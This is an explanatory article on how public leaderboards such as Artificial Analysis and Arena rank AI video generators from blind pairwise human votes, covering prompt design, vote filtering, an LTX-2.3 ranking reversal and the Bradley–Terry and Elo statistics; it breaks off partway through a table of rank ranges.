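# Ranking AI video generators by human preference

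## What are AI video generators, and why are they ranked by votes?

An AI video generator is a model that produces a video clip from text, images, sound or other video. New versions come out often. At least four companies, three of them Chinese, released one between 8 October and 25 November 2026. Public leaderboards compare the models by popular vote. A visitor watches two clips, made by different models from the same request, and picks the one they prefer without knowing which model made which. Software turns thousands of these choices into a ranking. Developers publicize high ranks. Runway (2025), a company in New York, gave its Gen-4.5 model's leaderboard rank in the first sentence of the announcement.

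The reasons for testing by poll lie in how these models work and in what people ask of them.

### From prompt to clip

The user's request is called the prompt. *GenAI Arena* (Jiang, Ku and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its voting site with the prompt "A woman in a purple snow jacket is skiing." In text-to-video, the user types that sentence and the model fills in everything else, including the woman's face, the slope and the camera position. In image-to-video, the user also supplies the first frame, such as a photograph of a woman in a purple jacket at the top of a run, and the model has to animate it without changing her face or jacket.

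Video editing starts from an existing clip, to which the user might want to add an orange jacket or falling snow, with everything else unchanged. The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou promises that its Kling 4.0 model can add, change or remove people and backgrounds in a video, and alter its weather, colours, materials and viewpoint (杨, 2026, *快手可灵 AI Kling 4.0 将于 10 月上线，支持 4K HDR 与 30 秒视频生成*). Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash lets users edit through conversation (Oberoi, 2026, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*), so they could ask for the orange jacket first and, after seeing the result, for the snow.

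Many current models also generate sound together with the picture, which is called native audio. In the skiing clip, this would include the scrape of the skis and the wind, and if the woman shouts, her lips should match the words. Users can also supply reference inputs, which are images, clips or recordings that fix a character, an object, a movement or a voice. A director who wants a particular actress on the slope can supply photographs of her, a clip of the turn she should copy and a recording of her voice. Seedance 2.5 Flash, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, takes up to 10 images, 5 videos and 5 audio files on Runway's platform, according to Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog*. Kling 4.0 takes up to 15 references in all, and up to 10 keyframes, which are pictures that the clip must pass through. Alibaba's Wan 3.0 also accepts text documents, spreadsheets and slides, according to 每日经济新闻's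 *阿里视频生成大模型Wan3.0正式上线* (2026).

Prompts used in practice can be far longer than the one about the skier. The first test in DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a November 2026 comparison of four generators, uses a prompt for a fight between two women in an office, with stage directions timed to the second. In the first five seconds, one woman throws a stack of folders, the other knocks it away with a kung fu block while her handbag stays perfectly still, and paper fills the air. A model can get many details wrong here that aren't in the skier prompt.

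### The same prompt, a different clip

If a user submits the skiing prompt twice, the generator produces a video of a different woman on a different slope each time. Most generators start from random noise and refine it step by step into a video that fits the prompt, so new noise leads to a new clip. Some clips are good, and others have errors such as a third ski. Chinese users call rerunning a prompt "drawing cards", after the paid lucky draws in mobile games, and they usually pay for each attempt too.

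This makes a developer's own demonstrations weak evidence, even when they are genuine. If one run in ten gives a clip worth showing, a developer who makes 50 runs has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one such clip to publish. A user who pays for a single run of the same model has a 10% chance.

The evidence that AI video generators fall short of their demonstrations is mostly anecdotal, so the size of the gap is hard to judge. A DoNews column describes launch events where every model looks fit for Hollywood, while creators complain that a heroine's face changes between shots and that shop signs appear in garbled Chinese. Its testers spent a hundred yuan on only a few videos, but this is one column's experience, and it gives no count of failed runs. Product features also suggest that first takes are often poor. In November 2026, Runway extended a draft mode for Seedance 2.5 that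 lets users make quick low-resolution takes and enhance only their favourite, which would be of little use if the first take were reliably good. *阿里巴巴推出视频大模型Wan3.0* (文, 2026) reports praise from business users who tried Wan 3.0 before its launch and got a complete 30-second car chase without repeated attempts. Praise in launch coverage doesn't test the model, but it does show that customers had come to expect repeated attempts with other models.

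### Why formulas fell short

A fair test would therefore score each of many ordinary runs, but video is hard to score. A program can check an arithmetic answer because only one is right, whereas countless different clips could satisfy the skiing prompt. A program can also confirm that a clip shows a woman in a purple jacket skiing, but two clips can both pass that check even if one has realistic snow spray and the other has legs that bend like rubber. Viewers also disagree about which faults matter. Some will forgive a stiff face if the mountain is beautiful, and others will not.

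Researchers did try to do the marking by formula, and two of their measures dominate the older literature. Fréchet Video Distance compares a whole set of generated clips with a set of real ones. A neural network that has learned to recognise actions converts every clip into a list of numbers. For each set, the researcher computes the average of these lists, μ, and their covariance, Σ, which describes how the numbers spread and vary together. With r for real and g for generated, the distance is

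|μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It is zero when both sets have the same average and the same spread, and it grows as they move apart. CLIPScore measures something else, the fit between picture and words. It relies on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions, which converts an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers that point in similar directions when the sentence suits the image. The score rests on the cosine of the angle between them. For a video, researchers can compute it frame by frame and take the average.

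Each of these measures could miss what a viewer cares about. The Fréchet distance describes a set of clips, so it cannot show which of two skiing clips is better. It also counts any departure from the real footage as a fault, even where the user asked for a cartoon. The averaged CLIP measure ignores motion, so it would be the same if the frames played in random order. Jiang and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, concluded in 2024 that automatic measures for video correlated poorly with human preferences. In their 2026 survey, *Visual Generation in the New Era*, Wu, Yang and colleagues still find CLIP-based scores and the still-image counterpart of the Fréchet distance increasingly inadequate. They also ask what it means for a generator to become "better", and argue that evaluations often overstate progress because they reward good looks more than sound structure, consistency over time, and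 cause and effect. Human voters may well favor good looks in the same way.

### One blind vote

People can vote without an answer key because they only have to answer an easier question, which of two clips is better. On GenAI-Arena, the site that Jiang and colleagues built at the University of Waterloo, a visitor types the skiing prompt. The site sends it to two models picked at random from those that do the task, and shows the two clips side by side without the models' names. The visitor can vote that the left clip is better, the right clip is better, they are tied, or both are bad. If a model's name is revealed during this process, the site does not count the vote.

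Voters only have to choose which of two clips they prefer, without rating either one or giving reasons. Hiding the models' names keeps a famous brand from collecting votes on its reputation. When the models generate the clips on the spot, the company cannot pick the best of 50, so voters see more typical output. A single vote carries very little information because it records one person's taste, on one prompt, with one run from each model, and a weaker model will often win by luck. Only a large number of votes can even this out, and they still measure preference. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of one such leaderboard, notes that the votes express users' subjective liking and do not test absolute ability.

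The method came from chatbots. In 2023 a group of researchers called LMSYS opened Chatbot Arena, where visitors put a question to two anonymous language models and voted for the better reply. GenAI-Arena applied the same method to image and video models in February 2024. It covered 35 open models, which anyone could download and run: 16 that made images from text, 9 that edited images and 10 that made video. By publication it had gathered just over 9,000 votes, about 6,300 of them for image generation. The remaining 2,700 or so were split between image editing and video, which is a small number for ranking 19 models.

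The video models were primitive by today's standards. Nine of the ten made two-second clips, and the tenth, Stable Video Diffusion, which led the video rankings in October 2024, made clips of two and a half seconds. Generating an output usually took between 5 and 120 seconds, so the team also stored finished outputs. Visitors could call up a random prompt with two stored results and vote immediately. This saved time and computing power and helped spread the votes evenly over the prompts, but visitors who used it were no longer judging their own requests. Operators of today's leaderboards also have to choose between stored outputs and visitors' own requests.

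Chatbot Arena is now a company called Arena, which runs its own video leaderboards. Arena tried out the video vote on the chat platform Discord before moving it to the web, where it began with 15 models. A visitor enters a prompt, with or without an image, gets clips from two anonymous models and votes. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests all kinds of AI models, runs the other leaderboard that developers like to cite.

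### Who makes the generators

OpenAI, whose Sora did much to make video generation famous, has left the field. 杨, in *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0*, reported in September 2026 that the Sora project had shut down and that some of its customers had moved to Chinese platforms. The main developers in early December 2026, with their current models, are these:

- Google: Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which Nangia (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, announced on 5 November. It generates and edits clips of up to 15 seconds.
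- ByteDance: Seedance 2.5, out since July and, by the account of 杨, the first choice of a great many creators.
- Alibaba: HappyWan, released on 8 December, which can make a 45-second clip in one go, according to 财经网's *阿里视频大模型HappyWan发布* (2026). Wan 3.0, which Alibaba released on 24 August, makes clips of up to 30 seconds.
- Kuaishou: Kling 4.0, open to all users since 15 October, also with clips of up to 30 seconds. Its video business now operates independently of the parent company.
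- MiniMax, a Chinese AI company: H3, which appears in 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026), a report on a Chinese benchmark from late October.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company: Grok Imagine Video 1.5, which 快科技 lists as a foreign model for comparison.
- Runway: Gen-4.5, from December 2025. Runway also sells access to models from its competitors, among them Seedance, Kling and Gemini Omni.
- Lightricks, an Israeli software company: the LTX family. One recent member, LTX Alphagen, separates a subject from the background of an existing video.
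- Shengshu, a Chinese start-up: Vidu Q4 Preview, from 8 October.
- Sand.ai, another Chinese start-up: MAGI-2, which can make 30 seconds of high-definition video with sound, as 罗 (2026), in *Sand.ai发布新一代视频生成模型MAGI-2*, reported on 25 November.
- Aishi, the Chinese company behind PixVerse: PixVerse V6.

Some of these names cover several products. ByteDance offers Seedance 2.5 Flash, a faster, cheaper version of Seedance 2.5, and Kuaishou has a Flash version of Kling 4.0 for users who care more about speed and cost. These versions can differ in picture quality, so a rank for one does not apply to the others.

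## How do the main leaderboards collect their votes?

Artificial Analysis and Arena both ask people to choose between two unlabelled clips, but they differ in who writes the prompts and whose votes count. Artificial Analysis writes the prompts itself and counts only the votes of people it has screened. Arena lets any visitor with an account write a prompt and judge the two clips that come back. A model can rank higher on one site than on the other without either site having made a mistake, because different people are judging clips made from different prompts.

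### Artificial Analysis: its own prompts, its own voters

Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* covered six benchmarks in early December 2026. Text-to-video, image-to-video and video editing each have one ranking for clips with sound and one for silent clips, and voters never compare clips from different rankings. Each benchmark has a version number, which goes up when the company changes the prompts, the list of models or the statistics. Text-to-video and image-to-video are at version 2.1, editing with sound is at 1.2 and silent editing is at 1.1.

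The text-to-video benchmark uses 1,000 prompts for clips with sound and 500 for silent ones. Artificial Analysis writes each prompt to fit one of ten use cases and one of ten capabilities. Most of the use cases are kinds of work, such as advertising, online retail, live-action film, architecture and interface design, but they also include personal clips, social media and "frontier" tasks at or beyond the limit of current models. The capabilities are things a model can get wrong, such as physics, human anatomy, camera moves, legible text and lip sync. The company writes its prompts to separate the best models, which already handle simple requests well, so it prefers large movements and several subjects that interact. A prompt for five skiers crossing each other's tracks would fit better than the one about the woman skiing in a purple jacket, which would probably be too easy. A person reviews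 every prompt before use.

Ten use cases and ten capabilities make 100 combinations, so the larger set has about ten prompts for each. For every matchup, the software picks a combination with equal probability, then draws one of its prompts at random. This keeps a popular kind of request from dominating the ranking, and it gives architecture the same weight as social media, regardless of how many people want each.

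The mix of use cases can noticeably change a model's win rate. Suppose a model wins 70% of its matchups on social media and personal clips and 45% in the other eight use cases. With equal sampling, it wins 50% overall. On a site where half of all prompts came from those first two use cases, the same model would win 57.5%. Artificial Analysis also publishes separate rankings by use case and capability, which help readers who care about only one of them. The company doesn't balance prompts by visual style. It tags each prompt with one of eight styles, but most prompts ask for photorealistic video, so a model that excels at stop-motion gains little from that strength in the overall ranking.

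Developers have some influence on this test even when they do nothing wrong. Artificial Analysis chose which capabilities to test based partly on its work with leading labs and the abilities they are pursuing, and its prompts draw on the developers' own prompting guides. This keeps the test close to the models' intended uses, but abilities that no lab cares about may get little attention.

### One matchup, step by step

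Suppose the software has drawn two models to compare and the prompt with the five skiers. The voter, whom Artificial Analysis calls an evaluator, switches between the two clips in a single player that shows each at full size. The software decides at random which clip goes on the left. This matters because position can affect votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a bias towards the left-hand model in some of its chatbot votes, which Arena had to correct for.

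Evaluators see short hints about what to look at, based on the prompt's use case, main capability and style. For the skiers, the hints might mention how the bodies move and whether the snow reacts. Hints probably make votes more consistent, but they also make voting less like ordinary viewing, because someone just reminded about physics may forgive a dull picture that would have put off a casual viewer.

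Evaluators pick the clip they prefer, but they cannot vote until each clip has played for at least 8 seconds. This stops them from voting after seeing only the opening frame. The standard clip lasts 10 seconds, so they could still miss a fault in the last two. For clips with sound, the company asks evaluators to wear headphones and judge the sound as well.

For text-to-video, about one matchup in five on Artificial Analysis is a quality check, which uses a pair on which earlier judgements strongly agree. These checks don't count towards any model's score. If an evaluator fails them, Artificial Analysis throws out all the votes from that session. A session of 50 matchups would contain about ten checks, and a person clicking at random would get all ten right roughly once in a thousand tries. The company does not publish the pass mark, so it may allow some wrong answers. It also does not state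 how many evaluators it has, where they live or their occupations. The checks are good at catching people who don't watch the videos. They may also remove a few who watch closely but have unusual taste, though there should not be many if the consensus on those pairs is as strong as the company describes. For image-to-video, Artificial Analysis mentions only that it screens evaluators beforehand.

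### Retiring prompts

A prompt that half the models once failed may become easy for all of them. Artificial Analysis retires prompts when votes on them no longer separate the models, or when people have stopped writing prompts like them. It does not publish its threshold for doing so.

For example, version 1.1 of the editing benchmark had 145 prompts, each made up of a source clip with sound and an editing instruction. The company removed 17 of them for version 1.2. Nine were instructions to extend a scene, which adds new footage and so isn't really editing, and the other eight were no longer useful for distinguishing between models. The company kept the remaining 128 and wrote 89 new ones, for a total of 217. Votes on the removed prompts stopped counting, so models that had done well on them lost that credit.

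Retiring easy prompts keeps the top models from tying, but the gaps in the ranking then reflect performance on hard prompts. Two models can be far apart on Artificial Analysis and still do equally well on a prompt like a woman skiing down an empty slope, because the company leaves out or removes such prompts. A user with simple needs should expect smaller differences in quality than the gaps in the ranking.

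### When did public votes stop counting?

Artificial Analysis used to present its video ranking as a public vote. In January 2026, it invited visitors to vote and, in return, find out which models they preferred. It still attributed the ranking to "blind user votes" on its *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* in June and on its *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* in August.

By October the wording had changed, and Artificial Analysis credited "validated private evaluators" on *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, an image-to-video leaderboard. The company said that ratings of silent clips still included public votes cast before 1 January 2026, while ratings of clips with sound used only private evaluators. Under the December methodology, public votes, including the old ones, do not count towards any of the six benchmarks.

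The company changed its description between late August and October, but gave a cut-off date in January. It may have stopped counting new public votes in January and left an outdated phrase on its pages until the autumn, or it may have decided later in the year to discard the public votes cast since January. The dates fit both accounts, and no date is available for clips with sound. It is therefore unsafe to assume that public votes decided the June ranking, whatever the page said at the time.

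Artificial Analysis does not explain the change in its methodology. The most likely reason is that it wanted the controls it now relies on. A company can ask a known group of people to wear headphones and can discard the sessions of those who stop paying attention, which is much harder to do with visitors who vote three times and leave. A private group is also harder for a developer's fans to join.

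### Arena: visitors write the prompts

Arena, then called LMArena, began collecting votes on videos through a Discord bot in the summer of 2025, which its *Video Arena Is Live on Web* describes as a small experiment. The first video leaderboards followed on 6 August. Other members of the Discord server could see the prompts and clips, so several people could vote on the same pair. The bot revealed the models' names after two votes, and Arena counted only the votes cast before that, so each pair contributed at most two. Arena based its main ranking on all of these votes and published a second ranking based only on votes from the people who wrote the prompts.

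The web version, which opened in January 2026, is more private. It works much like the blind vote on GenAI-Arena but has some rules of its own, which Arena (2026) lists in a help page last updated on 26 March. Visitors must log in and may wait up to 10 minutes for the two clips, which typically last 5 to 8 seconds and may or may not have sound. They have to watch both clips before they can vote, and Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote.

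Arena calls this battle mode. On other parts of its site, visitors can pick two named models to compare side by side, but those votes don't affect the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The video section had only battle mode as of March.

Voters on the web judge only clips made from their own requests. A visitor who asks for a woman skiing may have pictured dawn light and an empty mountain without mentioning either, and will probably prefer a clip that happens to match that picture. An evaluator at Artificial Analysis didn't write the prompt and can judge a clip only against its words. Visitors are therefore better judges of whether a clip is useful to the person who asked for it, while evaluators are better judges of whether the model followed its instructions.

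### Who votes on Arena?

Anyone with an account can vote on Arena, but some people are more likely to do so than others. Voting takes some patience, and in March Arena allowed each voter only two generations a day. Voters can download the clips and use them in their own projects, so the site should appeal to people who want a free video. It will appeal less to a film studio with unreleased material, because Arena collects the prompts and shares some of them.

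The daily limit also gives a rough idea of how many people take part. Arena's text-to-video total grew from 246,783 votes on 6 March to 420,893 on 12 May, or about 2,600 a day. If the limit stayed in force and allowed two votes per account, at least 1,300 accounts voted on an average day. A small group could have cast that many votes only by using many accounts.

Arena does not test its voters with known answers. It removes doubtful votes afterwards, using several filters that Arena introduced for its chatbot rankings and later extended:

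- **Revealed identities.** A language model looks for prompts that try to make a model disclose its name. For video, a request for a billboard showing the name of the model's maker might be one. In July 2025, before the video rankings existed, this filter removed less than 4% of votes.
- **Repeated prompts.** Software finds the most frequent prompts, keeps a limited number of votes on each and drops the rest. On the chatbot rankings this removed around 10% of votes. Arena switched it on for video in January 2026.
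- **Odd voters.** Since September 2025, Arena has also removed people whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous, on the grounds that their choices are arbitrary.

Careless votes that look ordinary will get past all of these checks. They are mostly noise, which narrows the gaps between models' scores but does little to favour one model over another. Artificial Analysis catches more careless votes, but Arena can tolerate some noise because it has so many votes.

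Arena also controls which models meet. Its leaderboard policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is ranked. Publicly available models are normally equally likely to appear in a battle, but Arena may show new and leading ones more often. It also tests unreleased models under code names, and at least one model in every battle must be public. As a result, vote totals are very uneven. On 12 May, one xAI model had 108,058 votes, having taken part in about a quarter of all battles, while the Alibaba model in second place had 6,266. To compensate, Arena gives less weight to the most frequent pairings. On Artificial Analysis's June ranking, every model except one newcomer had between 4,300 and 8,200 votes.

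### Merging Discord and the web

Arena kept its existing ranking when it moved to the web, and on 21 January 2026 it began counting web and Discord votes together. LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2026) had 111,314 votes on 12 January, all from Discord. LMArena had 132,205 by 21 January, and Arena (2026) had 160,923 six days later. Votes from before 12 January made up only about a quarter of the total in May.

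Arena had warned that scores might move as the audience grew, and some did. On 12 January OpenAI's best-placed model was fifth with 1341 points, 29 behind the leader, a Google model. On 27 January the two were level at 1370. Web visitors may have liked OpenAI's clips more than Discord users did, but they also brought new prompts. On 13 January Arena began removing repeated prompts from the video votes and applying its other filters more consistently. It described the effect on its rankings as minimal, with larger swings possible where votes were few. The totals alone therefore don't show how much of the rise came from a difference in taste.

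On 10 March, Arena dropped its separate ranking based on prompt authors' votes because voting had moved to the web, where only authors could vote. It did not announce that it had removed the older votes by other Discord users. If those votes still count, the current ranking mixes the judgements of prompt authors with those of other users, and outsiders can no longer compare the two on the leaderboard.

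### What each ranking can claim

| | Artificial Analysis | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the prompts | The company | Visitors |
| Who votes | Screened private evaluators | The author of the prompt; on Discord, other users too |
| What stays fixed | The prompt set, the mix of topics, the standard clip settings and the playback | The prompt within each battle |
| Guard against careless votes | Minimum playing time and hidden quality checks | Both clips must be viewed; filters remove suspect votes later |
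| What outsiders can audit | The written protocol | The ranking code, the log of rule changes and part of the votes |
| What a high rank means | Screened viewers prefer the model on a balanced set of hard prompts | Visitors prefer the model on whatever they chose to ask for |

When Arena opened its web version, it argued that Discord had limited participation and that a broader audience would bring more languages, kinds of prompt and uses, so the ranking would better reflect real-world performance. Arena adds that good evaluation should draw on lived experience as well as expert opinion. This is a good argument, because no company could think of everything people will ask a video generator to do, and new habits show up in visitors' prompts long before anyone updates a list of use cases. But Arena's visitors chose to take part, and a larger crowd of the same sort of people would be no more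 representative than a small one.

Artificial Analysis wants to identify the best model for particular kinds of work as well as the best overall, because one model may be best at human performance and lip sync and another at animation or on-screen text. That requires enough votes on every kind of prompt, including unpopular ones, and visitors won't supply those votes on their own. Artificial Analysis's design is more useful to an architect looking for a walkthrough of a building, while Arena's more directly tests which model pleases people who play with video generators.

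Arena is much easier to check from outside. Its ranking code is public, and the votes it has released include the prompts, pairings and outcomes. Anyone can run the code on these votes, but the release is partial, so they can't reproduce today's scores exactly. This openness matters more because Arena earns its money by selling evaluations to companies, including the labs whose models it ranks. Artificial Analysis states that it takes no payment from providers for a listing or a favourable result. Its written rules are unusually detailed, but the methodology offers no download of the votes or the full prompt set. Keeping the full set private has one benefit, since a developer with all 1,000 prompts could tune its model to them.

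### How LTX-2.3 Pro overtook LTX-2.3 Fast

A leaderboard's design can affect which of two models ranks higher, even when the same company runs both leaderboards. Lightricks released LTX-2.3 in March 2026 in two variants, Pro and the cheaper Fast. In June, Artificial Analysis ranked them for text-to-video with sound, and Fast led with 976 points to Pro's 958. In November, Pro led on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, with 885 points to Fast's 836.

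The drop in both scores means nothing by itself, because the points have no natural zero. Artificial Analysis fixes one model at 1,000 and measures the others against it. That model was Seedance 1.5 pro in June and is Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro), a stronger model, in version 2.1. Changing the fixed model shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the models' order. Kling had 1,093 points in June, so subtracting 93 from every June score puts Kling at 1,000, Fast at 883 and Pro at 865. Measured against Kling, Pro gained 20 points by November and Fast lost 47.

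Chance is not a good explanation either. The published margin of error for each model was 10 points in June and about 15 in November. Fast's 18-point lead became a 49-point lead for Pro, and that 67-point swing is far too large for those margins to explain. With those leads, Fast would be expected to win about 53 of every 100 direct matchups in June, and Pro about 57 of every 100 in November.

Several other things changed, or may have changed, between the two rankings:

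- **The prompts.** Version 2.1 counts only votes on the version 2 prompt sets. The June ranking had no version number and appears to come from an older set.
- **The voters.** The June page referred to users and the November ranking relies on private evaluators. For clips with sound, though, the evaluators may already have been doing the voting in June.
- **The opponents.** A few models left the ranking with version 2.1, and strong new ones such as MiniMax H3 had come out since June. If Fast does especially badly against the strongest models, meeting more of them would lower its score.
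- **The statistics.** Artificial Analysis revised its calculation of scores and margins between versions 2.0 and 2.1.
- **The clips.** The listed price of Fast rose from $2.40 to $3.60 per minute of video, and that of Pro from $3.60 to $4.80. The June prices were for each model's default settings and the November prices for the settings used in the benchmark, so this may be a matter of bookkeeping. It could also mean that the company made new clips with different settings.

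The two rankings alone cannot separate these causes, because Artificial Analysis published no ranking in which only one of them had changed. The image-to-video scores offer a partial clue. In August, Artificial Analysis had Fast at 955 and Pro at 952. In November, on its *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, Fast had 832 and Pro 840. Pro moved ahead there too, but the swing was only 11 points, and the two models were tied within the margins of error both times.

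The anchor, prompts and statistics had also changed for the image-to-video ranking. If the new statistics alone had caused the reversal, they would probably have moved the two models further apart on this task too, so the text-to-video prompts, or the clips made from them, are the more likely cause. In image-to-video, the first frame already shows the faces, clothes and setting, whereas in text-to-video the model has to invent them. Pro may be better at building a complicated scene from words, which the version 2 prompts require more often. This is a guess, but Artificial Analysis could test it. Rescoring the June votes with the new formula would isolate the effect of the statistics, and showing the June clips to today's evaluators would isolate the effect of changing the voters.

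## How do votes become a score and a rank?

The estimate that LTX-2.3 Pro would win about 57 of every 100 direct votes against LTX-2.3 Fast comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives each video generator a single number for its strength and predicts the votes between any two generators from their numbers. Artificial Analysis and Arena both use it to turn votes into points.

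### One strength per generator

Suppose generator A has a strength of 3 and generator B a strength of 2. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that A will win 3 of every 5 votes between them. With s for strength, the general formula is

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

The odds on A are s_A to s_B, here 3 to 2. These odds multiply across pairs, so if A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A should beat C at 6 to 1, or in about 86% of votes, even if nobody has compared A with C. A leaderboard can therefore rank dozens of models without showing every pair many times.

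Leaderboards publish logarithms of the strengths, because adding and subtracting points is easier than multiplying odds. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a model's score is

R = 400 × log₁₀(s) + c,

where c is the same constant for every model. If A leads B by d points, then s_A/s_B = 10^(d/400). Dividing the top and bottom of the first formula by s_A gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

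A 400-point lead therefore means odds of 10 to 1. Most leads at the top are much smaller. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis scored ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 at 1,211 points each for text-to-video with sound, and third-placed Kling 3.0 Omni at 1,099. For that 112-point gap, 10^(−112/400) is about 0.525, so either leader should win 1/1.525, or about 66%, of its votes against Kling.

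On 12 May 2026, Arena scored a ByteDance model at 1,457 and an Alibaba model at 1,435. These were evidently Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse-1.0, since *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports Seedance narrowly ahead of HappyHorse on Arena. With a 22-point lead, the higher-scoring model is expected to win 53% of the votes between the two. When scores are this close, every seven points of lead adds roughly one vote in a hundred.

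The constant c is arbitrary because votes depend only on the gaps between models' scores. Artificial Analysis sets c by fixing one model, the anchor, at 1,000. The June anchor, Seedance 1.5 pro, had a published margin of error of zero because its score couldn't vary. It had fewer votes than most other models, so its strength wasn't measured especially well, and any uncertainty about it showed up in the other models' margins.

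### Fitting all the votes at once

The usual way to estimate strengths from the votes is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the strengths that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. If A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and its chance of winning each one is p, the probability of that record is proportional to p⁶⁰(1 − p)⁴⁰. This is highest at p = 0.6, which corresponds to a lead of 70 points.

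With three models, there may be no set of scores that matches every result. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each by 60 votes to 40. Each result suggests a 70-point gap, but if A is 70 points above B and B is 70 above C, A must be 140 above C. The best compromise puts A 47 points above B and B 47 above C. It predicts that A will win 57% of its votes against B and 63% against C, although the actual figure was 60% both times. A's predicted wins still add up to 120, the number it actually won. In a maximum-likelihood fit of this kind, every model's predicted total equals its actual total.

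For a whole leaderboard, the software maximises

Σ w_ij × log[s_i / (s_i + s_j)],

where w_ij is the number of times model i beat model j, and the sum runs over all pairs in both directions. The logarithm turns a product of thousands of small probabilities into a sum without moving its peak. Where voters can declare a tie, the software can count it as half a win and half a loss, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes for the chatbot rankings.

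*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of those rankings, says the method works only if the comparisons connect all the models, at least indirectly, and are an unbiased sample. If Arena showed a group of new models only against one another, the votes would rank them within the group but wouldn't show whether any of them was better than Veo. If a new model won every one of its first votes, its fitted score would rise without limit, because a higher strength would always make that record more probable. This is one good reason to require a minimum number of votes.

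### Why the order of votes no longer matters

People often call these scores "Elo scores", but the leaderboards no longer calculate them as chess federations do. In chess, a player's rating changes after each game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted result).

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the prediction comes from the formula above, and K controls how much each vote changes the score. LMSYS used this method when it opened Chatbot Arena in 2023, and a copy of its early code on Hugging Face sets K to 4.

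The final rating, however, depends on the order of the games. Suppose models A and B start level, and A wins the first 100 votes and loses the next 100. A gains two points for its first win and slightly less for each later one, which puts it about 250 points ahead. It then loses more points for each of its first defeats, because it was the favorite. After 200 votes, A is about 160 points behind B, even though each has won 100. If wins and losses had alternated, the two would be practically level. Bradley–Terry uses only the totals, so it rates them exactly level whatever the order.

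Favouring recent games suits chess players, who improve and decline, better than it suits a generator whose trained parameters stay the same. LMSYS found that its ratings varied considerably under the chess method and tried averaging them over 1,000 random orderings of the votes. That steadied the scores but produced margins of error that were too wide. In December 2023, LMSYS announced the switch to Bradley–Terry. The ranking hardly changed, so the main benefit was more accurate margins of error. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil add in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that the game-by-game score never settles, however many votes come in. They also see an advantage in this, since such a score can follow real changes.

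Bradley–Terry has to assume that a model stays the same while votes are collected, but companies can alter a hosted model without telling anyone. LMSYS therefore began to rank two dated versions of GPT-4 separately, and their scores differed by 49 points. Artificial Analysis takes a similar precaution with video. When it starts getting a model's clips from a different host, it stops counting votes on the earlier clips.

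Glicko, a ranking system used in e-sports, is another alternative to the chess method. Researchers who compared four ranking systems found it the most consistent, especially when some models had far more comparisons than others. According to University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), Bradley–Terry could also be accurate, but only when models had similar numbers of comparisons. Otherwise it could overrate a new model, which is a concern on Arena because vote totals there are so uneven. The reweighting in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's public ranking code, can correct for which models were compared with each other, but it can't make up for the votes a new model doesn't have yet.

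### How many votes does it take to confirm a lead?

A 53% preference is hard to tell from a coin toss. If two models are equally good, the leader's share of n votes will typically stray from 50% by about 0.5/√n, which is one standard deviation. The usual 5% test declares a difference only when the share is at least 1.96 standard deviations from 50%. To pass that test 80% of the time, the true share has to be a further 0.84 standard deviations away, or 2.8 in all. Seedance's 22-point lead in May predicts a share of 53.16%, so

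0.0316 = 2.8 × 0.5/√n,

which gives n ≈ 1,960. The number rises quickly as the lead shrinks:

| Lead in points | Expected votes out of 100 | Direct votes needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4 | 9,500 |
| 22 | 53.2 | 1,960 |
| 50 | 57.1 | 380 |
| 112 | 65.6 | 80 |
| 200 | 76.0 | 30 |

Arena probably didn't have 1,960 votes between Seedance and HappyHorse on 12 May. HappyHorse had 6,266 votes, and if they had been spread evenly over the 38 other models, only about 165 would have been against Seedance. The real number may be higher, since Arena can show leading models more often. But most of the evidence for Seedance's lead probably came indirectly, from how the two models did against other models. The Bradley–Terry model can use this evidence because it assumes that a model's strength carries over from one opponent to another, and the result is less reliable the less this holds.

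### Confidence intervals and rank ranges

Leaderboards publish a margin of error with each score. On 6 March 2026, Arena gave its leader a score of 1381±16, a confidence interval from 1365 to 1397. If Arena repeatedly collected the same number of votes under the same conditions, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way should contain the score that unlimited votes would give.

One way to calculate the interval is the bootstrap. The software draws many random samples from the recorded votes, allowing repeats, and refits the strengths to each sample to see how much each score moves. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared the bootstrap with a formula called the sandwich estimate and chose the formula because it gave narrower intervals in large samples. The sandwich estimate also allows for some failure of the Bradley–Terry model. If no single strength predicts every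 matchup correctly, the interval still describes the best-fitting strength.

In a simple poll, four times as many votes would halve the margin of error, but leaderboard margins can shrink much more slowly. In May, an xAI model on Arena had 17 times as many votes as HappyHorse, but its margin was only slightly smaller, at ±7 compared with ±9. This is probably because extra votes on one model don't remove the uncertainty about its opponents, and because Arena gives less weight to pairings it shows very often.

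Arena uses the intervals to work out a rank range, the best and worst places a model could hold. These were the top seven on 6 March:

| Place | Developer | Score | Confidence interval | Rank range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1381 | 1365–1397 | 1–6 |
| 2 | Google | 1378 | 1364–1392 | 1–6 |
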